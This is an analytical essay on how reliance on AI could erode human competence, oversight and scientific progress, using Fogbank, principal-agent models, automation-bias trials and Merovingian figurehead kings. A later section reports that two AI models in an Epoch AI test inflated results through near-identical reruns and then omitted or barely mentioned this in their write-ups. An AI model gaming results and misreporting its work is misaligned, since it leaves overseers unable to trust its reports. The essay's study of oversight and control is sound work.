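Fogbank shows why it can be misleading to treat a society's competence as a sum of what individuals know, as Henrich's model and the knowledge-collapse model both do. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. About a decade later, when the government decided to refurbish the W76, the plant had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left.

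The scientists who had to recreate Fogbank were competent and followed the surviving records, but the new material was not quite right. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, they eventually found that modern methods removed an impurity the material needed. The old process had left the impurity in, but the original workers had never known it was necessary. Restarting production took years and tens of millions of dollars.

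Fogbank's retired workers probably took some tacit knowledge with them, the kind that people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. People often cite Fogbank as a case of this kind of knowledge, but no worker could have explained the impurity or shown it to an apprentice, because nobody knew that it mattered. The plant could make Fogbank because of its particular combination of people, equipment and ingredients, and it lost that ability when the combination was broken up.

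An institution could lose a skill to AI in the same way. If the grid company replaces its control room with an AI, its engineers may still pass every examination, but they will no longer have the old equipment, the informal arrangements with the power stations, or the habit of working together in an emergency. Testing each engineer would not reveal the loss, but a full restart drill probably would. The earlier case is also encouraging, because people who had kept their general scientific skills recovered what the institution had lost. A society in which individuals had stopped learning chemistry could not have done so.

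A society can also keep a skill that nearly everyone in it has lost, if a few specialists preserve it. Hardly anyone in Japan could build a large wooden shrine with traditional joints. But at Ise, carpenters rebuild the main shrines every twenty years, most recently in 2013, which is often enough for those who worked on one rebuilding to teach the next generation during the following one. These carpenters are far fewer than the thousands of learners that Henrich's model would require for a very difficult skill. Long apprenticeships presumably compensate by keeping *a* low.

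The twenty-year cycle also gives the carpenters a reason to train, which they would lack if they waited for the old buildings to fall down. But rebuilding is expensive, and it stopped for more than a hundred years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries because there was no money for it.

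## Can a society keep formal control without the competence to use it?

A country that had forgotten how to build wooden shrines could still decide where to put them, as long as somebody built what it asked for. The German sociologist Max Weber doubted that people who give such orders are really in charge. In a chapter on bureaucracy, published posthumously in 1922 and later translated by Gerth and Mills, he wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a king, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials. According to Weber, when Frederick the Great of Prussia decreed the end of serfdom, his officials ignored the decrees as the passing ideas of an amateur.

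Beetham (1997) explains in *Bureaucracy* that Weber expected officials to grow more powerful because only they could handle the complex administration of an industrial society. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who keep their offices but ask AI which laws to pass. These politicians would be amateurs in charge of a far more expert staff. Yet rulers can overrule their officials whenever they like, so Weber's claim needs an explanation of why they so seldom do.

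### What ignorance costs the person in charge

Aghion and Tirole, who credit Weber with the idea, explain it with a mathematical model. A boss (the principal) hires a subordinate (the agent) to find a project and carry it out. The possible projects look alike at first, and at least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both can investigate, and the principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, while the agent has probability *e*.

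If the principal is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the agent suggests. If she isn't, she approves the agent's proposal, because her own guess might be the disaster. The agent proposes the project that he likes best, which is also the best one for her with probability α. In the simplest version, a project is worth 1 to her if their interests agree and 0 if they don't. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect a benefit of

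E + (1 − E)eα

The first term covers the decisions she understands. The second covers those she doesn't understand (1 − *E*) but the agent does (*e*), when what suits him also suits her (α). If neither is informed, nothing happens and she gets nothing.

Suppose the principal is the board of the fictional country's grid and the agent is the AI, which is informed about 90% of decisions. The board used to understand 60% of them, but its engineering advisers have retired and it now understands 10%.

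| | Board understands 60% | Board understands 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests agree 90% of the time** | 0.924 | 0.829 |
| **Interests agree 30% of the time** | 0.708 | 0.343 |

The board has the same right to reject any plan in all four cases. Losing its advisers reduces its benefit by about a tenth if its interests and the AI's nearly always agree, and by more than half if they usually conflict. If the AI were always informed and always had the same interests as the board, the board would lose nothing by being ignorant.

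The board needs some education to find out what the AI's aims are, so worrying about those aims is also a reason to worry about the board's education. The board would normally discover a conflict of interest by noticing that the AI had passed over a better plan. It can notice this only when it understands the alternatives, so a board that understands 10% of decisions has few chances to discover a conflict.

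The board may then stay mistaken, because in the model the principal makes less effort to inform herself when she trusts the agent more. Each extra decision that the board understands is worth 1 − *e*α to it, which is 0.19 if α is 0.9 and 0.73 if α is 0.3. A board that believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will therefore value new advisers at only about a quarter of their real worth, and may reasonably decide not to hire the people who could have corrected it.

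Aghion and Tirole also describe a benefit of ignorance, which the example leaves out by keeping *e* fixed. An agent whose boss often overrules him has little reason to investigate, so he takes more initiative when she interferes less. Suppose *e* rises to 1 after the board loses its advisers. If the board's and agent's interests agree 90% of the time, the board's benefit would be 0.91, almost as much as before. If they agree 30% of the time, it would be only 0.37, because the agent would mostly use his initiative to pursue something else. An AI also may not need this encouragement to investigate.

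The simplest version may also understate the harm, because in it a bad proposal only wastes the principal's opportunity. Suppose instead that a plan which suits only the AI gives the board a loss of 1. With α at 0.3, an ignorant board that approved everything would lose 0.224 on average. It would do better to reject every plan it didn't understand, but it would do so only if it suspected that the AI's interests conflicted with its own.

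The right to reject plans can be useful even to a principal who knows little about them. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can sometimes refuse to approve anything until the agent shows that his proposal is not harmful. This requires what they call hard information, which she can verify immediately and without effort. A calculation showing that the grid could survive the loss of its largest power station is hard information to a board with good engineers, but a board without them would have to take it on trust. Losing competence can therefore weaken a board's veto as well as its ability to choose.

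### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

The board in the example lost its advisers to retirement, but supervising a machine can also erode the knowledge a supervisor needs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in automated factories and cockpits. Engineers automate a process partly because they think the human operator is unreliable. They then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, and make the operator responsible for watching the machine and taking over if it fails.

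Taking over is hard for an operator who has grown rusty. He may overshoot like a beginner and have to correct the correction, when he once adjusted the process in a few smooth steps. He usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than normal at a time when he has less. He also lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which nobody can do before an emergency. She was already worried that automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose successors would not have their skills.

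Watching the machine is also difficult, though it seems easier. Even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Engineers can install an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

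Even an alert operator cannot process as many factors as the machine he monitors, or do so as quickly. He cannot check each decision, so he can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. But the company bought the machine because human judgment was not good enough for the job. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

People can supervise some work they could not do themselves, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Someone who cannot design a bridge can still tell if it has collapsed. Supervision is closest to impossible when the supervisor cannot follow the reasoning and will not see the result until much later, as with a decision about how much spare capacity a power grid should have in ten years.

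Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. If operators have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Her last irony is that operators of the best machines may need the most expensive training, because those machines rarely need help and so give them the least practice. Managers are also likely to find that training hardest to justify, since nothing has gone wrong for years. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

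### When the AI's advice is wrong

Researchers can test how well people supervise AI by planting mistakes in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that did this in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

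The researchers randomly chose half the physicians to receive recommendations with errors for three of the six patients. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the difference on the other three was about twice as large. Nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI did these doctors more harm than good. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

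*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much a reviewer's own skill matters. The researchers gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
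|---|---|---|
| **Little** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderate** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Great** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With good advice, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at results on ordinary days would see little reason to pay for experience. With bad advice, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though they were still wrong more than half the time. The study compares different people rather than following the same people as they lose skill, but it suggests that a profession with fewer experts would let more of an AI's mistakes through.

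Asking the AI to explain itself may not help much. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, a biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and images meant to explain its advice gave no significant protection. A formal right to decide provides only authority, while meaningful oversight also takes knowledge, room to think and a real opportunity to intervene, according to an argument reported in the same paper.

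People can also fail to notice that they are supervising badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Some of the code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

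Skill helped here too. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at delegating doesn't seem to replace practice at programming. The programmers readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. They caught half of the silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit Bainbridge's view that a machine's successes make people less watchful.

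Even attentive people may add little to an AI's judgment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Always choosing the correct side would therefore have improved on the AI alone by 8.9 percentage points, but choosing by how confident each side was improved on it by only 0.4, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Specialists would presumably do better in their own subjects than these participants, who were recruited online, but stronger AI models leave fewer mistakes for anyone to find.

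*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges often override algorithms that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a trial. In one experiment, they followed the recommendation 70% of the time. One study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, but another found that the defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from its advice. A judge who overrides an algorithm has effective control over the decision but may still decide badly.

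In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who stood to earn money for accuracy were more willing to override wrong advice. Professionals with a reputation to protect might therefore be more careful than volunteers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. The trials are good evidence that a person with the final say often fails to use it well, but they are weaker evidence about institutions, which can appoint several reviewers and give them weeks instead of minutes.

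### Kings in name only

A famous story about a monarchy that kept its title but lost its power is that of the Merovingians, the dynasty of Frankish kings who ruled most of what is now France and western Germany in the early Middle Ages. The head of the royal household, called the mayor of the palace, gradually became the most powerful man in the kingdom. In 751 the mayor Pippin deposed the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, and took the crown.

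Einhard, the biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne, wrote that the later Merovingians had nothing left but the name of king, their flowing hair and their long beards. The king sat on the throne and received ambassadors, but he gave them answers that the mayor had suggested or even ordered. He sounds much like the fictional grid board, reading out decisions that somebody else has made.

Einhard was not a neutral witness, because he was writing for the family that had taken the throne and needed to justify it, as the medieval historian C. Dale Brittain points out in *Rois fainéants* (2025). *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals* criticizes historians for treating him as a reliable commentator, and its author admits to having trusted the official annals too. Most historians no longer date the dynasty's decline from the death of Dagobert I in 639, according to Yaniv Fox's chapter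 *Regibus solo nomine regnantibus* (2023).

The *Liber Historiae Francorum*, the only surviving chronicle from the decades around 700, does not portray the king as helpless, according to Gerberding's *A Critical Study of The Liber Historiae Francorum* (1982). The leading nobles chose a legitimate Merovingian and governed with him through counsel, and king and mayor depended on each other. In a court record from 13 December 709, King Childebert III's court ordered the agents of the mayor Grimoald to restore market tolls to the abbey of Saint-Denis. This looks like a king overruling his mayor, but the University of Tübingen's database classes the case as a sham trial, so the parties may have agreed on the result beforehand.

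Even a sham trial suggests that a royal judgment was worth having. Charles Martel, Pippin's father, ruled without a king for his last few years, but his sons put Childeric on the throne in 743, apparently because they needed a legitimate king to make their rule acceptable. The Merovingians' formal position gave them some leverage as long as powerful people needed it. By 751 Pippin had enough support among the nobles and the clergy to do without a Merovingian king.

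This history doesn't show that the kings lost power because they were incompetent. The mayors had land, armed followers and useful marriages, and a brilliant king without these might have done no better. But like the British monarchy, the last Merovingians kept a formal right after losing most of the power that once went with it. A society that still has its votes and vetoes after a century of automation can't conclude from this that it is in control.

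### How amateurs control experts

Weber's dilettantes often do rather well, because controlling experts doesn't require having their expertise. A health minister need not be a doctor, and voters who couldn't run a central bank can vote out a government after prices double. Patients choose surgeons, and juries decide between expert witnesses. Democracy has continued even though government has become too complicated for the average voter.

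Amateurs can manage this in several ways, one of which is to compare rival advisers. A minister who doubts her officials can ask a university, an industry group or an economist the opposition favours, and watch how they answer one another. She may notice that one side has no reply to an objection, even if she couldn't have worked out the right answer herself. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a rival adviser raises *E* without requiring the principal to become an expert. Weber himself recommended something similar in 1918, when he argued that the German parliament should have the right to hold inquiries and cross-examine experts under oath.

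This works only if the advisers are independent. Suppose two advisers each miss 10% of dangerously flawed plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they trained at the same school and the second misses half of what the first misses, both will miss 5%. If the second simply repeats the first, both will still miss 10%, although the minister may feel much safer.

Amateurs can also judge experts by results, provided that the results are visible and arrive in time. Voters notice a blackout at once, but major blackouts may be too rare to show them in time that an operator is careless. Suppose a careless operator causes one every ten years on average, and a careful operator one every fifty. With a 10% chance of a major blackout each year, the careless operator has about a 66% chance of getting through a four-year term without one. Most boards that had appointed a careless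 operator would therefore face the voters without having had a major blackout.

Finally, the principal can dismiss an expert who fails. Aghion and Tirole call one version of this "contingent delegation". The agent acts without asking permission, and the principal reviews what he did and can stop it, though stopping it also harms her. She does best to let small losses pass and intervene when a loss is larger than that harm. Their political example is a president, whom a legislature can remove only through a damaging impeachment.

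The threat of dismissal therefore depends on having a usable replacement. Suppose a poor operator costs the country €2 billion a year more than a good one would. If the board can switch for €500 million, it should do so immediately. If switching means weeks without electricity, at a cost of €50 billion, the savings would take 25 years to cover it. The board could then have good reasons to keep the poor operator, even though it would still have the legal right to dismiss it.

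### Would AI advisers help?

The minister and the voters can keep control despite their own ignorance partly because their society is full of experts. When officials mislead the minister, a retired engineer may write to a newspaper, or a professor may publish a different estimate. If nobody in the country understood the grid, no engineer or professor could challenge the officials, and AI would have to do it instead.

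A society might use its formal control very well with help from AI. A second opinion from an expert is expensive, so most people seldom get one, but an AI can provide one almost free. A small town could have one company's AI look for flaws in a plan made by another company's AI. The same tools could help ordinary voters, who have never had a staff of advisers.

But the second AI may not be independent. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and copy one another's methods, and Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. Agreement among ten systems could therefore be no better evidence than one system's answer. To learn whether their errors differ, somebody would have to test them on problems whose answers people already know. The board could also ask two systems that disagree to find a test whose result they predict differently.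 If the grid's operator could run that test, for instance by disconnecting a power station, the board could see which prediction came true without following the whole dispute.

AI could likewise make results easier or harder to see. An independent system could search the grid's records for near misses, which are far more common than blackouts and would reveal a careless operator sooner. But if the AI that runs the grid also writes the reports, the board is relying on that AI to assess its own work. Like Bainbridge's automatic controllers, a capable AI might also compensate for faults so smoothly that few near misses appear before a fault that is too large for it to handle.

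Another AI could in principle take over in hours, while a new generation of engineers would take years to train. But the replacement would need access to the same controls and data, and a company would have to keep it ready even though it earns nothing most of the time. A grid company that wants to save money will be tempted to rely on one supplier, and after some years only that supplier's AI may be able to predict how the equipment behaves. Having two AI systems from the same supplier would not give the board much of a choice either, since replacing one with the other would leave it dependent on that supplier.

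A society could therefore lose the skill of running its grid and still control the grid effectively, if it kept its oversight skills and had another machine as a backup. It is less certain that the society would pay for these safeguards, because the same pressures that make people hand over the work also make a second adviser, an independent inspector and an idle replacement look wasteful.

Suppose a country has no grid engineers, but it has three competing systems that can run the grid, keeps public records of near misses, and practises switching between the systems every year. It might have more control than a country with a hundred engineers and a single system it dares not turn off. Someone would still have to understand why the yearly switchover is worthwhile and persuade voters to keep paying for it after thirty years without a blackout.

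## Does enfeeblement bring stagnation?

Lost competence doesn't by itself determine whether progress stops. A country that relies on three competing AI systems to run its grid could go a century without a blackout and still have the same grid at the end. If the systems kept improving the grid instead, its people would be just as enfeebled.

### How progress could stop or go wrong

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) puts such futures into different categories, depending on whether humanity ever reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, while flawed realization means that it does, but in a way that loses most of the value the future could have had. His remaining categories are extinction and the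 later ruin of a civilization that had matured well.

Permanent stagnation has three subtypes and flawed realization has two. An enfeebled society could fit any of the five, and the last column gives invented examples.

| Bostrom's subtype | What happens | An enfeebled version |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateauing** (stagnation) | Progress levels off far below maturity | AI keeps everything running but improves nothing, and no person can |
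| **Unrecovered collapse** (stagnation) | Civilization loses much of its technology for good | The AI fails and nobody can rebuild what it ran |
| **Recurrent collapse** (stagnation) | Civilization collapses and recovers again and again | Survivors relearn the skills, build new machines and forget again |
| **Unconsummated realization** (flawed) | Technology matures, but little good comes of it | Machines perfect every technology, while people have no idea what they want from it |
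| **Ephemeral realization** (flawed) | A mature civilization starts well but is bound to decline | People live well until the machines' aims slowly drift, and nobody can correct them |

Bostrom's example of unconsummated realization is a world in which machines without conscious experience replace people. Such a world could be immensely rich but have nobody to enjoy the wealth. Its technology would not have stagnated, so "stagnation" is the wrong word for that future.

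The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that even a long pause in progress would be dangerous. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stops halfway. Similarly, the longer a civilization can engineer a pandemic but cannot yet defend itself against one, the more likely a disaster becomes.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand each year. The chance of at least one is then about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. If better vaccines and air filters would remove the danger after a hundred years, a civilization that stopped inventing before then would face a much larger total risk. This argument holds only if new technology removes more danger than it adds, which is open to doubt because technology also makes engineered pandemics possible.

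MacAskill's argument doesn't require people to understand the vaccines. A machine-designed vaccine would protect them just as well, provided somebody could make it and persuade people to take it. He also discusses AI as a possible way out of stagnation, because it could do research that a shrinking population could not.

### What keeps knowledge growing

The economist Charles Jones has worked out what a halt in progress would take. His model, set out by Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Somebody has to invent the spreadsheet only once, and then a million workers can use it. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which grows at the rate

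R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the stock of ideas and *R* is research effort, measured by the number of researchers. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and less than 1 if some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

For knowledge to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to grow as fast as *A*^β. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, *R*^λ grows at λ*n* and *A*^β grows at β times the growth rate of knowledge, so knowledge must grow at λ*n*/β in the long run.

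Jones estimates that β is about 3 for the American economy if λ is 1. American productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, although the number of researchers has risen greatly. Research on computer chips has been easier, with a β of about 0.2, but keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years still took 18 times as much research at the end of a period of about fifty years as at the start.

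With λ at 1 and β at 3, the model gives these results.

| Research effort | Stock of ideas |
|---|---|
| **Grows 10% a year** | Grows about 3.3% a year |
| **Grows 1% a year** | Grows about 0.3% a year |
| **Stays the same** | Keeps growing, but each doubling takes eight times as long as the last |
| **Shrinks 1% a year** | Levels off about 60% higher, if it was growing 1% a year at the start |

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) worries mainly that families are having fewer children. He uses the phrase "Empty Planet" for the case in which living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. But people could also stop doing research because machines do it, or get worse at it because they are out of practice. In Jones's model, either change would have much the same effect as a fall in the number of researchers.

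Suppose AI made every researcher half as productive, and the damage then stopped. Knowledge would end up about 21% lower than it otherwise would have been, because the cube root of one half is about 0.79. But it would eventually grow as fast as before, provided the number of researchers kept rising. Knowledge would plateau only if total research effort kept shrinking.

Jones makes a similar point about education. Researchers with twenty years of schooling are more productive than those with none, but if every generation gets the same twenty years, schooling doesn't make each one more productive than the last. He attributes perhaps a quarter of recent American growth to rising education, and expects education to level off because lifespan limits how long people can spend in school. If Russell is right that people will stop bothering to learn, education would decline and reduce growth instead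 of adding to it.

Jones's model may be too optimistic about enfeeblement. People in it never forget an idea, so it can produce Bostrom's plateau but not a collapse. Jones mentions an economist's earlier suggestion that Tasmania's losses show knowledge decaying, though that economist thought this mattered little for the world as a whole. In the knowledge-collapse model, by contrast, knowledge disappears unless people keep renewing it.

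### Gunsmiths who did not improve their guns

Progress can also slow among people who have kept their skills. Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. After the civil wars ended, the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking, and during more than two centuries of peace few people had reason to want a better gun. When American warships arrived in 1853, most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, though European armies had long since switched to flintlocks and then to percussion locks.

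The gunsmiths were still competent. One of them, Kunitomo Ikkansai, built an air gun after studying a Dutch one, and in the 1830s he made a reflecting telescope good enough for him to draw sunspots. But Japanese gunmaking lacked demand, competition and regular contact with foreign designs.

Once Japan wanted modern guns, it caught up quickly. In 1880 its army adopted a modern rifle of Japanese design. Foreign models and teachers helped a great deal, but presumably it also helped that many people in Japan could already work metal to fine tolerances. An enfeebled society that stopped progressing would have no such people.

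### When machines do the research

Jones's equation doesn't require researchers to be human. If machines supply *R*, research effort can grow as fast as companies build computers and improve the software, however many people are born or go to university. With the same λ and β, if machine research effort grew 30% a year, knowledge would grow 10% a year, even with no human scientists. New ideas might also lead to better machines, which would produce more ideas.

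Delegation has helped progress before. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 87% of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if they had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they had. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did, so businesses gained by handing over more tasks. Workers presumably lost skills through some of the same handovers.

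However, the remaining human tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", can hold back everything else. A factory with unlimited engines and ten sets of wheels can build only ten cars. Research may be similar, since somebody has to choose a question, propose an answer and check it. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

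A simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's formula shows what enfeeblement could do here. Suppose research consists of proposing ideas and checking them, and more of one is a poor substitute for less of the other. If their elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one can replace the other, is one half, the number of usable results is

1 / (1/ideas + 1/checks)

| | Ideas | Checks | Usable results |
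|---|---|---|---|
| **People do both** | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Machines propose, skilled people check** | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| **Machines propose, people half as skilled check** | 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| **Machines do both** | 100 | 100 | 50 |

As long as people do the checking, a hundredfold increase in ideas only doubles the results. If those people then lose half their skill at checking, the gain disappears. But once machines can check ideas as well as they propose them, people's skill no longer affects the results. Enfeeblement is therefore most likely to slow progress while machines do most of the research but people still do an essential part.

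That period could be long. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve slowly at the tasks they keep. If people got worse at those tasks, growth would be slower until machines took them over too.

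### A third of the famous problems in six months

Mathematics has recently progressed much faster than mathematicians can absorb the results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models.

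A month earlier, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the AI fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, so the AI mostly didn't succeed by searching through examples until one worked.

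About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection that nobody can supervise a machine whose reasoning is beyond them, because Lean can verify a proof even if no person can follow it. Somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the question mathematicians were asking. That takes mathematical understanding, but usually much less than finding the proof, so a fairly small group could check the statements for a large amount of machine mathematics.

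The results come from a society that isn't enfeebled. Its mathematicians are as skilled in 2026 as they were in 2025, and the AI learned from their work. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick of his, and two papers that use it, in the AI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". An AI that combines human ideas in new ways can make progress for a long time, but nobody knows how far it would get if people stopped supplying new ideas.

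The results do establish that machines can make discoveries before people are able to, and can use them in further discoveries before anyone understands them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" that task to AI as well. If people did outsource it, mathematics could keep growing after mathematicians had stopped following it.

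### Progress that is harder to check

Other research has no equivalent of Lean. To find out whether a new way of training AI works, researchers have to run experiments and interpret the results honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their results with a technique that people had recently developed and the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

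Neither model came close to matching the human technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain after adjusting for how slowly the model's method ran, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper did better but still fell short of the human technique.

The test reflects one moment in a fast-moving field. Owen and Bye say that the same models would have far outscored those of a year before. A month later, the evaluation group METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the test does show that a system can be excellent at mathematics and still be a poor substitute for a research team. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)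 similarly found that, on ordinary tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

For an enfeebled society, how the models failed may matter more than their scores. Both models reran nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would sometimes look good by chance, and their records show they predicted this would inflate the results. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Skilled researchers at Epoch AI read the records and threw out the false gains.

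A society without such researchers might have announced two discoveries. If that happened often enough, its journals would be full and its machines would report steady improvement, but its medicines would work no better than before. People might eventually notice from their lifespans or power bills. In a slow field such as dementia prevention, that could take decades.

### More papers on fewer subjects

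AI can also make individual scientists more productive while making science as a whole less exploratory. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify the papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

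Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. A biologist choosing between a protein family that thousands of people have measured and one that nobody has may pick the first, because AI can do more with it. Her choice is reasonable, but it leaves the second family unmeasured.

In Jones's model, crowding of this kind would probably appear as a lower λ, because more researchers would duplicate one another's work. If λ fell from 1 to 0.5 and β stayed at 3, research effort that grew 10% a year would make knowledge grow about 1.7% a year instead of 3.3%. But the 4.6% figure is small and doesn't translate into any particular λ. The study also compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't. Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools early and also prefer crowded, fashionable subjects, in which case AI would explain less of the difference.

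Most of the papers also predate AI agents that can run their own projects. Agents could make the narrowing worse if thousands of copies of one model pursued the same hunch. They could also reverse it, because a research agency can assign them to an unpopular protein that scientists might avoid for the sake of their careers. Somebody would have to decide that unpopular subjects were worth the money, which is another decision that requires some knowledge of the science.

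### Whose progress?

A century from now, machines might have cured most cancers with drugs whose workings no person understands. A patient would obviously see this as progress. A biologist who wanted to know how cells work might say her science had ended, because people understood cells no better than their grandparents did. The two could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether their civilization was stagnant.

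Under Bostrom's definitions, human enfeeblement need not bring stagnation. He explains in a note that by "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include machines. If machines reached technological maturity, humanity in this sense would not have stagnated, however little people had contributed. He could still call the result a flawed realization if the machines had no experiences, or if people gained little of value from them.

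MacAskill's climber can also accept help from machines, since a working vaccine protects people from a pandemic whoever designed it. Russell and Rousse would be less satisfied, because a discovery that nobody understands is of limited use for their purposes. Russell wants people to keep learning and deciding for themselves, and Rousse wants them to keep finding out what matters to them.

Moral progress is harder to hand over to machines than medicine. Slavery ended partly because enough people became convinced that it was wrong, and Rousse's example of "sexual harassment" shows how much a new way of describing a wrong can change. A machine might work out that some common practice is cruel, and people might behave better by giving it up on the machine's advice. But if they didn't understand the reason, they might go back to it as soon as the advice changed. An enfeebled society's technology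 could therefore improve rapidly while its moral views stopped developing, or changed only when its machines did.

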